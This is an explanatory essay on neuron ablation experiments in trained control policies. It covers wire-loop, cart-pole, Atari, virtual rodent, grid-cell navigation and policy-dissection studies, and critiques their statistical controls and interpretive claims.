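These results are reassuring for studies of which neurons matter to a task. They are less relevant to the wire-loop study, because a drop in accuracy doesn't show which way the action shifted. Two methods could identify the same group as most important and still give different results on whether removing it shifts the action consistently in one direction. In the six-neuron example, zero and mean ablation differ on both points.

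### Activity outside the trained range

The value that replaces a neuron's activity can also disrupt later layers, which may not respond sensibly to combinations of activity they never received during training. According to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), this risk is greater with zeros in transformers, the usual architecture for language models, because all components read from and write to a shared stream. Zeroing a component that is irrelevant to a task may therefore disturb later components that matter to it. In the study's experiments, a reduced model had to keep more components to perform well when the rest were replaced with zeros than when they were replaced with means.

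Giving each neuron a realistic value doesn't completely solve the problem, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove geometrically in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activities of two neurons, plotted against each other, fill a disc of radius $r$ around some centre. One input puts them at $(r, 0)$ relative to the centre and another at $(0, r)$. Taking the first neuron's activity from the first input and the second neuron's from the second gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. This is outside the disc, so the two values never occur together naturally, although each is normal on its own. The same can happen with any shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes. Replacing one group's activity while leaving the rest of the layer alone creates this kind of mixture, even when the replacement comes from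 a real input.

Grant and colleagues consider a change harmless if the next layer's weights cancel it out, and harmful if it activates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, particularly when that pathway produces the behaviour the researchers predicted. They stress that an unnatural combination doesn't by itself invalidate a result, and that the harm depends on what the researchers claim.

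Setting neurons to zero sometimes does less harm than setting them to their means. This was true of the image classifiers in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, probably because ReLU neurons often output zero. A neuron that is usually either silent or strongly active may almost never output its mean. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* found that, in small classifiers trained with a penalty on large weights, means sometimes did less harm in the first layer, while zeros usually did less harm in the second.

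This problem is probably minor for the wire-loop networks. If the ablated layer was the last hidden layer, an unusual combination could not affect any later neurons, and the shift came only from the terms missing from a sum. The fixed offset is a more serious concern in that case. If the experimenters ablated the 400-neuron layer, the next 200 neurons could have amplified or reversed the change, and both concerns would apply.

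### Clusters in data without clusters

K-means sorted the fifty wire-loop removals into six clusters, but it would also have returned six clusters from unstructured data. For example, it divides points spread evenly along a line into equal segments and returns each segment as a cluster, even though the data have no gaps.

Points spaced evenly along a line have no natural clusters, but dividing them into clusters can still give a fairly high silhouette score. For a large number of points, the score is about 0.63 with two clusters and 0.55 with six, both well above the 0.309 in the wire-loop study. By a common rule of thumb, scores above 0.7 indicate strong structure, scores from 0.5 to 0.7 indicate reasonable structure, and scores from about 0.25 to 0.5 indicate weak structure that may be artificial. The scores for evenly spaced points fall in the 0.5 to 0.7 range, so a score in that range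 doesn't guarantee that the clusters are real.

The score also depends on the number of dimensions, because random points in many dimensions are all about equally far apart. A point is then hardly closer to its own cluster than to the next one, and the score falls towards zero. A score of 0.309 therefore makes it unlikely that the fifty removals were independent noise in all 48 coordinates. But points spread smoothly along a few directions could give this score. Random offsets would produce such a spread, because a pure offset has only two numbers, one for sideways motion and one for rotation.

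The **gap statistic** is a standard way to compare a clustering with unstructured data. Let $W_k$ be the total squared distance that k-means leaves with $k$ clusters. The experimenter generates many artificial datasets with points scattered evenly over the range of the real data, clusters each of them, and calculates

$$\text{Gap}(k) = \text{average of } \log W_k \text{ over the artificial data} - \log W_k \text{ for the real data}$$

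A large gap means the real points are more tightly clustered than scattered points would be. The usual rule picks the smallest $k$ whose gap is no more than one standard error below the gap for $k + 1$. The gap statistic can also select a single cluster, which means finding no clusters. The silhouette score is undefined for a single cluster, so a search from 2 to 12 could not have returned that result.

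Chance also explains how the five networks spread over the six clusters. Eight removals, about the average size of a cluster, drawn at random from the fifty would miss any given network with a probability of 0.14, and so would include 4.3 of the five networks on average. The clusters in the experiment included 4.5 on average. The mixing does suggest that the networks had similar ranges of effects, but networks with random offsets would also have similar ranges, especially after the experimenters normalized each network's data.

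### Controls for a directional claim

Two parts of the 2018 result are harder to attribute to chance. First, each of the fifty groups kept the same direction across all 24 images. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, about 15% of random groups would change direction on at least one image even if activities varied by only 10% of their average, so the chance that none of the fifty would is well below one in a thousand. Something must have kept the directions stable, but it need not have been specialization. Neurons that rise and fall together would have this effect, whereas a group that responds to particular bends would vary more between images. Second, the silhouette score has an isolated peak at six clusters. Smoothly spread data would more naturally give similar scores for neighbouring numbers of clusters, but with only fifty points the peak could still be an accident.

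Resistance to damage doesn't require specialized groups either. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, classifiers trained with dropout rates of 0.1 to 0.3 lost little accuracy until the share of removed neurons exceeded the dropout rate, even when their training labels were random. Each wire-loop removal also took out a smaller share of neurons than the dropout rate, which supports the idea that dropout made those networks resilient.

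A convincing study would start by publishing the shift on every image, split into its constant and varying parts. To show that a group responds to left bends, the researchers would compare its mean-ablation shifts on left bends with those on other images, then shuffle the image labels thousands of times to see how often the shuffled labels give as large a difference. Han and colleagues did this with the domain labels of their tasks, using 10,000 shuffles. Even 24 images in three equal categories are enough for this test, because there are more than 700,000 ways to choose which eight count as left bends. The researchers should also check the result on images that were not used to choose the group.

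Testing a claim about position requires comparing the groups with many random divisions of the same layer, at several group sizes. If the readout is linear, this takes almost no extra computing, because one pass of the images through the intact network gives all the activities, and the shift for any group can be calculated from those and the readout weights. The experimenters could also repeat the clustering for each division to learn how often random groups give a score of 0.309 or a peak at six. Because of permutation symmetry, groups of adjacent neurons should look like typical random groups. To show that training has concentrated a function in some neurons, researchers would need to choose groups by activity, connections or effect, and test them against random groups of the same size.

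These studies also need a comparison network that lacks the skill in question. Han and colleagues repeated their neuron selection and overlap comparison on GPT-2, an older model that could do the language tasks but did worse than chance on the three kinds of reasoning. Tasks of the same kind still shared 2.7 times as many of their most important neurons as tasks of different kinds, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the six large models. The difference in GPT-2 was statistically significant, and most of it came from the language tasks. For a robot policy, the comparison network could be an untrained network, or a trained one with its readout weights shuffled among the neurons. Both would have offsets too, so the useful comparison is how much larger the effects are in the original trained policy.

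## Cart-pole and Atari agents run with missing neurons

All the wire-loop results came from stored images, so they don't show what happens when a damaged agent's mistakes change what it observes next. Two members of that team, Richard Meyes and Tobias Meisen, tested this with Moritz Schneider in *How Do You Act?*. They used simulated control tasks, where failures can't damage equipment, and let every damaged agent run for a whole episode.

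### Three tasks and a sliding window

All three tasks involve keeping a pole or pendulum upright. In cart-pole balance, the agent moves a cart along a rail to keep the pole on top of it from falling. In cart-pole swing-up, it has to swing the pole up first. In pendulum swing-up, which has no cart, the agent applies a torque at the joint and aims to hold the pendulum upright with little effort, according to *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022), which uses the same benchmark.

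Meyes and colleagues trained one DDPG agent for each task. Each agent's actor had 400 neurons in its first hidden layer and 300 in its second, with ReLUs and layer normalisation, which recentres and rescales the values in a layer. The intact agents reached returns of 886.4 on cart-pole swing-up, −275.87 on pendulum swing-up and 1,000 on cart-pole balance. They then rescaled the returns so that each task's lowest value was 0 and its intact agent's return was 1.

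For each ablation, they held a window of adjacent neurons at zero for the whole episode. They then moved the window 10 neurons along the layer and ran the agent again. Window sizes ranged from 5% to 90% of a layer. Like the wire-loop groups, each window is a random sample of the layer, but the windows overlap heavily. A window of 120 neurons has 29 positions in the first layer, but neighbouring positions share 110 neurons, and only three windows fit in the layer without overlapping. Failures at many consecutive positions can therefore come from a few important neurons that stay inside the window as it moves.

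On average, the return fell as the window grew, but the pattern depended on the task and the layer:

| Task | Neurons removed from the first layer | Neurons removed from the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | Slow, steady decline | Sudden, large loss even with small windows |
| Pendulum swing-up | Slow, steady decline | Little loss up to a third of the layer |
| Cart-pole balance | Generally no loss up to half the layer | Sudden, large loss even with small windows |

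Some removals raised the return on the swing-up tasks. Meyes and colleagues suggest that some neurons work against each other and that removing those on one side helps. But these removals may simply have had a better episode than the baseline, since the paper compares each removal with a single baseline value and reports no repeated episodes. Even an undamaged controller's return can vary a great deal from run to run. Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, found that typical controllers with a high mean return still produce many persistent low-return solutions.

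### When a shift leaves the return unchanged

Many of the removals had little effect on the return, but this doesn't mean that they left the actions alone. Feedback can absorb a consistent shift, as in the earlier example of a car that settles slightly off centre. The simplest mathematical version has one position $x$, with a target at 0, and an action $u$ that sets the speed:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = u, \qquad u = -kx + d$$

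The term $-kx$ steers back towards the target, and $d$ is a constant shift of the kind that zero ablation can cause. The solution is

$$x(t) = \frac{d}{k} + \left(x(0) - \frac{d}{k}\right)e^{-kt}$$

so the agent settles at $d/k$ instead of 0. If $k$ is 2 per second and $d$ is 0.1 metres per second, it settles 5 cm from the target, which may cost almost no reward. A fixed-input test would show a shift of 0.1 on every observation. But once the damaged agent has settled, its action is $-k(d/k) + d = 0$, the same as the intact agent's action at the target. Anyone who compared only the average actions of the two running agents would find no shift at all.

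Removing a group can also weaken the agent's response to its position. If the group contributed $-gx - d$ to the action, removing it leaves $u = -(k-g)x + d$. The constant $d$ moves the resting point, and the $gx$ term reduces the steering strength from $k$ to $k - g$. With $g = 1.5$ in the example above, the agent settles 20 cm from the target. With $g = 2.5$, it steers away from the target, and its error soon grows tenfold every 4.6 seconds.

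An upright pole allows less damage, because gravity makes any lean worse. Adding a term $ax$ for gravity gives

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (a - k + g)\,x + d$$

and the agent stays near the target only if $k - g$ is greater than $a$. With $a = 1.5$ and $k = 2$, losing slightly more than a quarter of the steering response is enough to drop the pole. A threshold of this kind would produce sudden losses like those in the cart-pole tasks, with little warning from the return before the threshold. Redundancy among the neurons could also explain why the balance agent tolerated losing half its first layer.

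Past the threshold, errors compound. An error that grows by 5% per step is more than 130 times as large after 100 steps, while one that shrinks by 5% per step almost vanishes. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), a study of agents that learn by copying an expert, attributes the difference to stability, meaning how sensitive a system is to small disturbances. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) gives a one-variable example in which the correct response depends on an unknown sign, and any smooth, deterministic policy lets the error grow exponentially for one of the two signs. Growing errors also take an agent into situations it never encountered in training, where its responses may be useless.

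An agent can keep balancing a cart-pole even when damage changes its actions a lot. *Towards self-organized control* (2021) controlled a cart-pole with a grid of cells that update from their neighbours. Damage to the grid could make its outputs almost random, yet the agent still kept the pole up for several hundred steps. However, the grid repaired itself after damage, whereas an ablated neuron stays silent for the whole episode.

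### The claim that each layer has its own skill

Removing first-layer neurons harmed performance on both tasks with a swing-up, and removing second-layer neurons harmed performance most on both tasks with a cart. Meyes and colleagues inferred from this pattern that the first layer represents how to swing the pole up and the second how to control the cart.

The evidence for this is weak. The comparison uses a separately trained network for each of the three tasks, so a difference between tasks could also be a difference between training runs. A simple response may also be enough for balancing, since the agent sees only a narrow range of pole angles unless it fails. Many first-layer neurons would then be unnecessary whatever they represent. The rescaled returns aren't fully comparable across tasks either, because the return that corresponds to 0.5 depends on the worst return in each task.

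The network's design may also explain the cart-pole results. In the usual arrangement, layer normalisation adjusts the sums entering each layer before the ReLU. The second layer's normalisation can then undo some of the damage from removing first-layer neurons, but no normalisation follows the second layer. This would make the first layer more tolerant of removals regardless of its function. It doesn't explain the pendulum agent, whose second layer was more tolerant.

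The study's own examples also count against the inference. In two of them, the agent could still swing the pole up but couldn't keep it balanced. After what appears to be a first-layer removal, the agent dropped the pole, swung it up again and failed again. After a second-layer removal, it balanced the pole briefly and then dropped it, and the pole spun at high speed until the end of the episode.

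A more direct test would use only the cart-pole swing-up agent and start some episodes with the pole hanging and others with it upright. If the first layer were specialized for the swing-up, some first-layer removals should ruin only the episodes that start with the pole hanging, while second-layer removals should disrupt control of the cart from either start. Even this result would locate neurons that a skill depends on, not a layer that contains the whole skill, because observations must pass through both layers to reach the output.

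### Correlations between neurons and actions

Meyes and colleagues calculated the correlation between each neuron's activity and the action over an episode to see how individual neurons contribute. A value near +1 or −1 means that the neuron's activity closely tracks the action, in the same or the opposite direction. In the intact cart-pole swing-up agent, first-layer correlations were mostly weak.

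Removing 20 of the 400 first-layer neurons, numbers 100 to 119, made this agent fail. The correlations of the remaining neurons rose more than after almost any other removal of that size. Removing neurons 270 to 289 also caused failure, but one passage in the paper reports a general increase in correlation after this removal, while another reports a low mean and variance. Most removals that left the correlations near their original pattern did not cause failure.

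They concluded that the task needs many neurons with general roles instead of a few that each push in one direction. But we should expect weak correlations whenever many neurons contribute to an action. If an action were the sum of 100 independent contributions of equal size, each would have a correlation of only 0.1 with the action, even though together they determined it completely.

The change in correlation may also result from the failure. An agent that has dropped the pole receives different observations from one that is balancing it, so its neurons and actions would vary differently even if the remaining neurons worked normally. Testing with fixed inputs would remove the effect of the agent's behaviour. The relation between correlation and return also changed with the task. High returns went with low variance among the correlations in both cart-pole tasks, but with a high mean and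 high variance in pendulum swing-up.

Overlapping windows could help explain why neurons 100 to 119 matter. The windows covering 90 to 109 and 110 to 129 each remove half of them. If the agent didn't fail after either removal, the failure would depend on losing both halves together. If it failed after only one, the search could narrow to ten neurons. The paper doesn't single out these two windows.

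### Paths in activity space

Meyes and colleagues also tracked the activity of the whole first layer through an episode. At each step, the activities of its 400 neurons are the coordinates of a point in 400 dimensions, so an episode of 1,000 steps gives 1,000 points. To plot these points in two dimensions, they used UMAP, which links each point to its nearest neighbours and then arranges the points so that linked ones stay close together. Unlike principal component analysis, UMAP can bend and stretch the data.

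In the plot for the intact cart-pole swing-up agent, the points followed one path while the pole swung up. When the cart reached the end of the rail and reversed, the points jumped to another path as the agent steadied the pole. During balancing, they alternated between two paths, which Meyes and colleagues matched to the two directions of cart movement. These paths merged when the cart and pole were almost still and separated again when the pole began to tip. The plot for a damaged agent that still solved the task showed similar paths. The two alternating paths were missing for an agent that couldn't balance the pole, and the points for the agent with the spinning pole formed a ring.

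They had expected the activity to settle into a single state as the pole came to rest. They took the two paths as a sign that very similar situations can produce very different activity, and suggested that the same state may evoke different activity depending on when it occurs. But the network they describe has no memory, so identical observations always produce identical activity, whenever they occur. A pole can pass through the same angle while falling left or right, and these observations differ because the velocities differ. Rapid switching between left and right could therefore create two paths in the observations before they reach any neuron.

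The distance between the paths is also uncertain. According to *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), distances in plots of this type aren't interpretable. *EmbedOR* (2025) found that UMAP tended to move some close points far apart in plots of handwritten digits and clothing images. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) warns that clusters in a plot may not be clusters in the original space. Measuring the distance between the two states in all 400 dimensions would show whether they are far apart. Applying UMAP to the observations alone would show whether the two paths are already present there or arise in the network.

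The plots help show when an agent begins to fail. They don't show that leaving the usual path causes the failure, because being in an unfamiliar situation is enough to produce unfamiliar activity.

### Atari agents with few active neurons

Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, chose groups by activity instead of position. The agents played Atari games from the screen. Three convolutional layers turned each input into 3,136 numbers, which passed through two fully connected layers of 64 neurons. In most agents, the convolutional layers kept their random starting weights, and training changed only the later layers. Norton counted a neuron as active if its average activity was above 0.01. Norton then zeroed either all the active or all the inactive neurons in a layer and let the agent play, for 100 episodes in the main tests.

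In Pong, where scores run from −21 to +21, three agents with 5, 7 and 11 active neurons in the first fully connected layer scored +14.1, +18.4 and +18.7. Without those neurons, all three scored −21. Zeroing the inactive neurons instead hardly changed the score. Norton concluded that the active neurons were necessary and sufficient.

Removing all the active neurons in a layer is a drastic test, however, because the remaining neurons stay close to zero on every screen. The later layers then receive nearly the same input all the time, and the agent can no longer react to the ball. The result shows that the agent needs to see the game, but not what any of the neurons do. Norton also cites scores of −21 after removal, from the fifth million training steps onward, as evidence that the active group mattered before the agents could play. Two of the three intact agents were already scoring −21 at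 that point, so removal couldn't lower their scores.

Removing one neuron at a time is more informative. Another Pong agent had only three active neurons, and removing one of them lowered its score from +19.4 to +7.4. This neuron's activity differed little between moving up, moving down and staying still, but it was correlated with the critic's estimate of future reward, so Norton described it as a value encoder. Encoding value can't explain the lower score, because the critic's estimate isn't used to choose actions after training. The neuron must also have affected the actor, perhaps by interacting with the other two neurons or by supplying a constant input that the actor had learned to rely on.

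A low score also doesn't measure how much the actions changed. Norton tested Breakout agents with no neurons removed in a version of the game that repeated the previous action a quarter of the time, and one agent's score fell from 351 to 26.

### Functional and vestigial neurons in Freeway

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic. Cars push the chicken back but don't end the game, so an agent that presses "up" on every frame gets about 65% of the best score without using the screen image. Norton called a group of active neurons functional if removing it ruined the score and vestigial if removing it made no difference. The table shows five of the agents.

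| Convolutional layers | Active neurons in first fully connected layer | Intact score | Active first-layer neurons removed | Active second-layer neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 21.1 | 21.5 | 21.4 |
| Random | 4 | 22.0 | 21.9 | 21.9 |
| Random | 2 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random | 5 | 20.8 | 0.0 | 22.4 |
| Trained | 62 | 30–31 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The first agent had no active neurons in either fully connected layer, so its output biases alone made "up" the preferred action on every frame. The agent with four active neurons did equally well without them.

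Norton classed the agent with two active neurons as functional because its score fell from 21.2 to 0 under zero ablation. But the agent with no active neurons scored almost exactly 21.2 by always going up. The two neurons may have been responding to the traffic with little benefit, or they may have supplied a constant push towards "up". In the second case, zero ablation would leave biases that favour another action, and the chicken would never cross. Mean ablation would preserve the push and remove the response to the screen, so a score that stayed near 21 would mean that the neurons were functional only as a constant offset.

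The scores of the agent with five active neurons make the offset explanation more likely for that agent. It scored 0 without its active first-layer neurons but 22.4 without its active second-layer neurons. Everything the first layer detects has to pass through the second, so if the agent had needed to see the traffic, removing the second-layer neurons should have hurt its score too. It seems that the biases left after the second-layer removal favoured "up" and those left after the first-layer removal did not.

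There is much stronger evidence that the agent with trained convolutional layers responded to the screen. It scored 30 to 31, well above what constant pressing achieves, and its score fell to 0 after either removal.

### What inactivity indicates

Norton also used the number of active neurons as a measure of a game's complexity, since Pong agents had the fewest and Space Invaders agents the most. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, withdrew this conclusion. Subtracting the average Pong screen from every input raised the number of live neurons in the first fully connected layer from between 3 and 6 to between 59 and 63, out of 64. The game and the random convolutional layers were the same. (This count includes any neuron that switches on for at least 1% of screens. By the earlier threshold of 0.01, the new agents had 38 to 53.)

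The explanation is the inputs' offset, Norton's term for the distance of their average from zero divided by their spread. Most of a Pong screen is a bright background that never changes, which gives the inputs to the first fully connected layer a typical offset of 27.5, compared with 2.9 in Breakout and 1.3 in Space Invaders. When the offset is large, a neuron with random weights is usually either on for every screen or off for every screen. A ReLU neuron that is always off gets no training signal, so ordinary training can't revive it.

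Before training, neurons that are always on have large, nearly constant activity on Pong screens, so setting them to zero mostly removes an offset from the input to later layers. Training may change this, but the small groups of active neurons in the Pong agents could still have carried large constants as well as information about the ball.

Studies also define "inactive" differently. A dead neuron outputs zero on every input, while a dormant one, as defined in *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025), has low activity relative to the rest of its layer. A neuron can therefore become dormant because its neighbours grow more active. Researchers use dormancy mainly to judge whether a network can keep learning, but *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that, in a network with layer normalisation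 and connections that skip layers, dormancy fails to identify neurons that can no longer learn. None of these measures shows whether a neuron affects the agent's current actions.

Norton checked some of the later agents by removing the live neurons, which should ruin the score, and then the dead ones, which should leave it about the same. The check passed in the first Breakout experiments and only just passed in Space Invaders, but failed in three other experiments. Norton did not run it on the Pong agents with 59 to 63 live neurons, so it is unknown how many of those neurons the agents used.

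## Groups chosen by when their neurons are active

Norton's activity threshold does not identify what the active neurons do. Other researchers have compared recordings of neurons with recordings of the agent's behaviour, then removed or activated the neurons whose activity matched the behaviour. This approach relies on the often false assumption that a neuron active during a movement helps to cause it.

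### From recordings to groups

The simplest rule ranks neurons by how much their activity changes during a behaviour. Neurons differ in their usual level and range, so researchers first convert each activity to a z-score:

$$z_i(t) = \frac{a_i(t) - \bar a_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the neuron's activity. A neuron with a z-score of 3 during a jump is three standard deviations above its own average.

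Frequency matching suits repetitive movements such as walking. If a robot's body sways twice a second, a neuron whose activity rises and falls twice a second may control the sway. For an agent that moves through a space, researchers can instead map each neuron's average activity at every location and look for patterns such as activity along the walls.

Clustering needs no description of the behaviour. It treats each neuron as a point whose coordinates are its activities on all the recorded inputs, and groups points that lie close together. Principal component analysis, which the wire-loop study used to plot its removals, can also find patterns in which the activities of many neurons rise and fall together. A principal direction gives every neuron in the layer a weight, so it doesn't define a separate group to remove. Researchers instead shift the layer's activity along the direction and observe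 the effect.

### Why an active neuron may have little effect

If a policy has a linear readout, mean ablation of neuron $i$ shifts the output by

$$-w_i\,(a_i - \bar a_i) = -w_i\,\sigma_i\,z_i$$

A ranking by z-score uses only the last of these three factors. Suppose neuron A has a z-score of 3 during a turn, a standard deviation of 0.1 and a readout weight of 0.2, while neuron B has a z-score of 1, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a weight of 0.8. The ranking puts A first, but removing A shifts the output by 0.06, while removing B shifts it by 0.4.

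Another problem with recordings from a running agent is that neurons and movement affect each other. A robot's sensors send its joint angles to the policy, so the activity of a neuron that only registers a leg's position will track the leg's movement as closely as that of a neuron that moves the leg.

Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, compared neurons' activity with their causal effects in an echo state network of 36 neurons that was trained to continue a chaotic time series. An echo state network is a recurrent network (one that feeds its own activity back into itself) in which training changes only the readout weights. The researchers silenced thousands of combinations of neurons and used a method based on Shapley values to calculate each neuron's average contribution to the output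 at every time step.

Neuron 32's activity looked almost flat, staying between −0.0003 and 0.007, but its contribution was large. Some neurons' contributions rose and fell with their activity, while others moved in the opposite direction or were unrelated to it. The readout weights explained part of the mismatch. The neuron with the largest weight had a small range of activity and a large range of contributions, and the neuron with the smallest weight had the reverse. This pattern held when Fakhar and colleagues repeated the analysis with 50 random seeds.

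A simpler example in the same study shows why the weights are only part of the explanation. Fakhar and colleagues added 30 sine waves together and found that each wave's contribution to the sum was the wave itself. When they passed the sum through tanh, the contributions became distorted, because the effect of removing one wave depended on the total of the others.

The result doesn't transfer directly to trained policies. The network fed its output back in as an input, so a small change at one step altered all the later ones. Compounding errors may explain some of neuron 32's large contribution. Errors can compound in the same way when a policy is tested in a closed loop.

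In image classifiers, too, the most active neurons can differ from those whose removal most affects accuracy. Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, trained three classifiers and used UMAP to plot every neuron according to its activity on 9,984 test images. Neurons with similar responses formed clusters, which they call functional neuron populations. They then coloured the neurons by their activity on one image, by how selectively they responded to one class, and by how removing them changed the accuracy for each class. The three colourings highlighted different clusters. For example, the neurons most selective for trousers weren't always the most active on an image of trousers.

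Meyes and colleagues concluded that no single measure describes a neuron's role. Their comparison between activity and selectivity is fairly convincing, but their colouring of neurons by the effect of removing them is less so. The classifiers lost little accuracy when 10% of a layer was missing, so removing a single neuron or channel must usually have had a tiny effect. The plots scaled those effects to the largest one, which could have made noise look like structure.

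### The virtual rodent

Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent*, used recordings to choose neurons in a policy that controls a simulated rat. The body has 38 controllable degrees of freedom, a camera on the head, and sensors for posture, movement and touch. A single policy learned four tasks:

- running along a corridor and jumping over gaps
- collecting orbs in a maze
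- climbing out of a bowl with hilly ground
- touching an orb twice with a forepaw, 800 milliseconds apart, with a tolerance of 100 milliseconds

The agent received no label for the task and had to recognize it from the camera image.

The network is built from LSTMs, recurrent layers in which each neuron carries a stored value, the cell state, from one time step to the next. An LSTM called the core sends its output to a policy module, which has one to three LSTM layers and produces the movements. The policy layers also receive sensory information directly through shortcuts. Each layer in the analysis has 128 neurons. The core was trained only on the critic's errors, so it was trained to predict reward.

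Merel and colleagues recorded 25 trials of each task. Core activity typically changed over 1 to 10 seconds, while activity in the policy layers changed within a second. Core activity also differed more between tasks. The researchers inferred that the core tracks the task and the expected reward, and that the policy layers turn this context into movements that several tasks share.

Merel and colleagues tested the inference by removing neurons during the double-touch task. Two separately trained agents had developed habitual movements, rearing up and a spinning jump, to reach the orb. The researchers ranked neurons by how strongly their z-scored activity changed during these movements, then clamped the highest-ranked neurons to their mean values. Clamping 64 neurons in the final policy layer disrupted the spinning jump. When they clamped neurons in the core, the rat could still jump but sometimes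 missed the orb.

Because this was mean ablation, losing the neurons' average contribution to the motor commands can't easily explain the failed jumps. But the 64 neurons are half of the last layer before the output, and any half of that layer probably carries much of the variation in the commands. Merel and colleagues don't describe ablating 64 random neurons, or the 64 that changed least during the jump. Without such a comparison, the experiment shows that the jump depends on the final layer but not that the ranking found neurons with a special role in jumping.

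The comparison between layers has a similar weakness, because the policy layers are closer to the motors and can use their sensory shortcuts when part of the core is missing. The difference between misdirected jumps and failed jumps is more informative, since it concerns the kind of error as well as its size, but the evidence comes from two agents and from videos of example trials. Merel and colleagues plotted the success rate, which fell further after policy removals than after core removals at several group sizes. However, a success rate can't distinguish a bad jump from a good jump in the wrong direction. They could have measured this difference by recording the rat's spin and its distance from the orb on every trial.

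### Silencing grid-like units

Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) ran a navigation experiment with better controls in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*. They built an agent inspired by grid cells, neurons in the mammalian brain that each become active at many places arranged in a hexagonal lattice. Neuroscientists have proposed that animals use these cells to work out a straight route to a remembered goal.

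The agent contains two recurrent networks, a grid network and a policy network. The grid network estimates the agent's location, mainly from its velocity. Banino and colleagues trained the grid network by supervised learning and the policy network by reinforcement learning. About 21% of the units in one layer of the grid network developed grid-like activity. To identify them, the researchers mapped each unit's activity across the floor, scored the map for hexagonal regularity and compared the score with those of shuffled maps.

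Whenever the agent reaches the goal, it stores that layer's activity as a "goal grid code". The policy network then receives the stored code along with the layer's current activity. In principle, comparing the two gives the distance and direction to the goal.

Banino and colleagues silenced a quarter of the units in the goal code, choosing them in three ways:

| Silenced units | Average score over 100 episodes |
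|---|---|
| Most grid-like | 126.1 |
| Random | 152.5 |
| Patchy activity, but not grid-like | 151.7 |

Each arrival at the goal earned 10 points, so silencing the grid-like units reduced the agent's arrivals by between two and three per 90-second episode. Banino and colleagues describe the units silenced in the control, which scored 152.5, as non-grid units in the accepted manuscript and as random units in the supplement, but the conclusion is the same either way.

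The patchy units are the more useful control because they also respond to location. Silencing them harmed performance no more than silencing random units did, so the greater harm from silencing grid-like units was associated with their regular lattice rather than with spatial activity in general. Banino and colleagues also estimated the distance to the goal from the policy network's activity. The correlation with the true distance was 0.45 after random silencing and 0.38 after silencing grid-like units.

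The effect size was modest, at 0.38. If this is a difference in standard deviations and the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an episode with random units silenced would beat one with grid-like units silenced only about 61% of the time. Banino and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned to work with missing units, because they had to train it with an incomplete goal code to prevent a catastrophic drop in performance. This training also makes it less likely that silencing units disrupted the policy for unrelated reasons.

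### Matching neurons to movements and activating them

Neuroscientists stimulate parts of the motor cortex and observe which movements follow. *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (Li, Peng et al., 2022) adapted this approach to trained policies, to let a person steer an agent by activating a few of its neurons, without retraining it.

They ran each agent for five episodes and recorded every hidden neuron along with measurements of the agent's movement, such as speed and yaw rate (how fast it turns). They then divided each recording into short overlapping windows and calculated how strongly each frequency was present in each window. The result is a spectrogram. For movement $j$, the method selects the neuron with the most similar spectrogram:

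$$m_j = \arg\min_i \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{\text{episodes}} \sum_d \sum_\omega \left\lVert S_i(d, \omega) - S_j(d, \omega) \right\rVert$$

where $S_i(d, \omega)$ is the strength of frequency $\omega$ in neuron $i$ during window $d$, $S_j$ is the same for the movement, and $N$ is the number of episodes. Unless the recordings are put on a common scale first, the choice can depend on the units of measurement, because changing degrees to radians changes the size of $S_j$.

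The spectrogram contains no timing within a cycle, so it doesn't indicate whether raising the neuron's activity increases or decreases the movement. Li and colleagues estimate this from the average phase difference $p$ between the two signals at their main shared frequency:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{2\lvert p \rvert}{\pi}$$

$\rho$ is 1 if the neuron's output and the movement rise together, and −1 if one rises while the other falls. To produce a movement, the method holds the neuron's output at $v = c\rho$, where $c$ sets the strength. The researchers usually chose $c$ by trying different values and watching the agent. In Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, holding one neuron at a positive value moved the robot left, and holding it at a negative value moved the robot right.

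The main test was simulated driving, which the policies learned on 50 maps with light traffic and no obstacles. Li and colleagues tested them on 20 new maps with about three times as many cars, as well as traffic cones and broken-down vehicles. Five licensed drivers could help a policy either by taking over the steering and pedals or by pressing keys that activated the selected neurons. The table gives the results for a policy trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. Each collision adds 1 to the safety cost.

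| Driver | Success rate | Safety cost per episode | Steps with human input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 75% | 3.37 | 0 |
| Policy, with people taking over the controls | 92% | 0.32 | 30.6 |
| Policy, with people activating neurons | 95% | 0.05 | 2.6 |
| People alone | 95% | 0.47 | 405.6 |

For a policy trained with another algorithm, SAC, neuron activation raised the success rate from 75% to 95% and reduced the safety cost from 5.75 to 0.80. The method also worked on PPO policies, with success rates of 90% for those with six hidden layers and 88% for those with ReLU neurons.

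The person needed few keypresses partly because each press held a neuron at its forced value until they chose another behaviour or a preset time ran out. The policy also kept driving, and its steering may have made the forced activation easier to use. When the policy's steering counteracts a constant push, the car settles slightly to one side of its lane, which is a good position for passing a broken-down vehicle.

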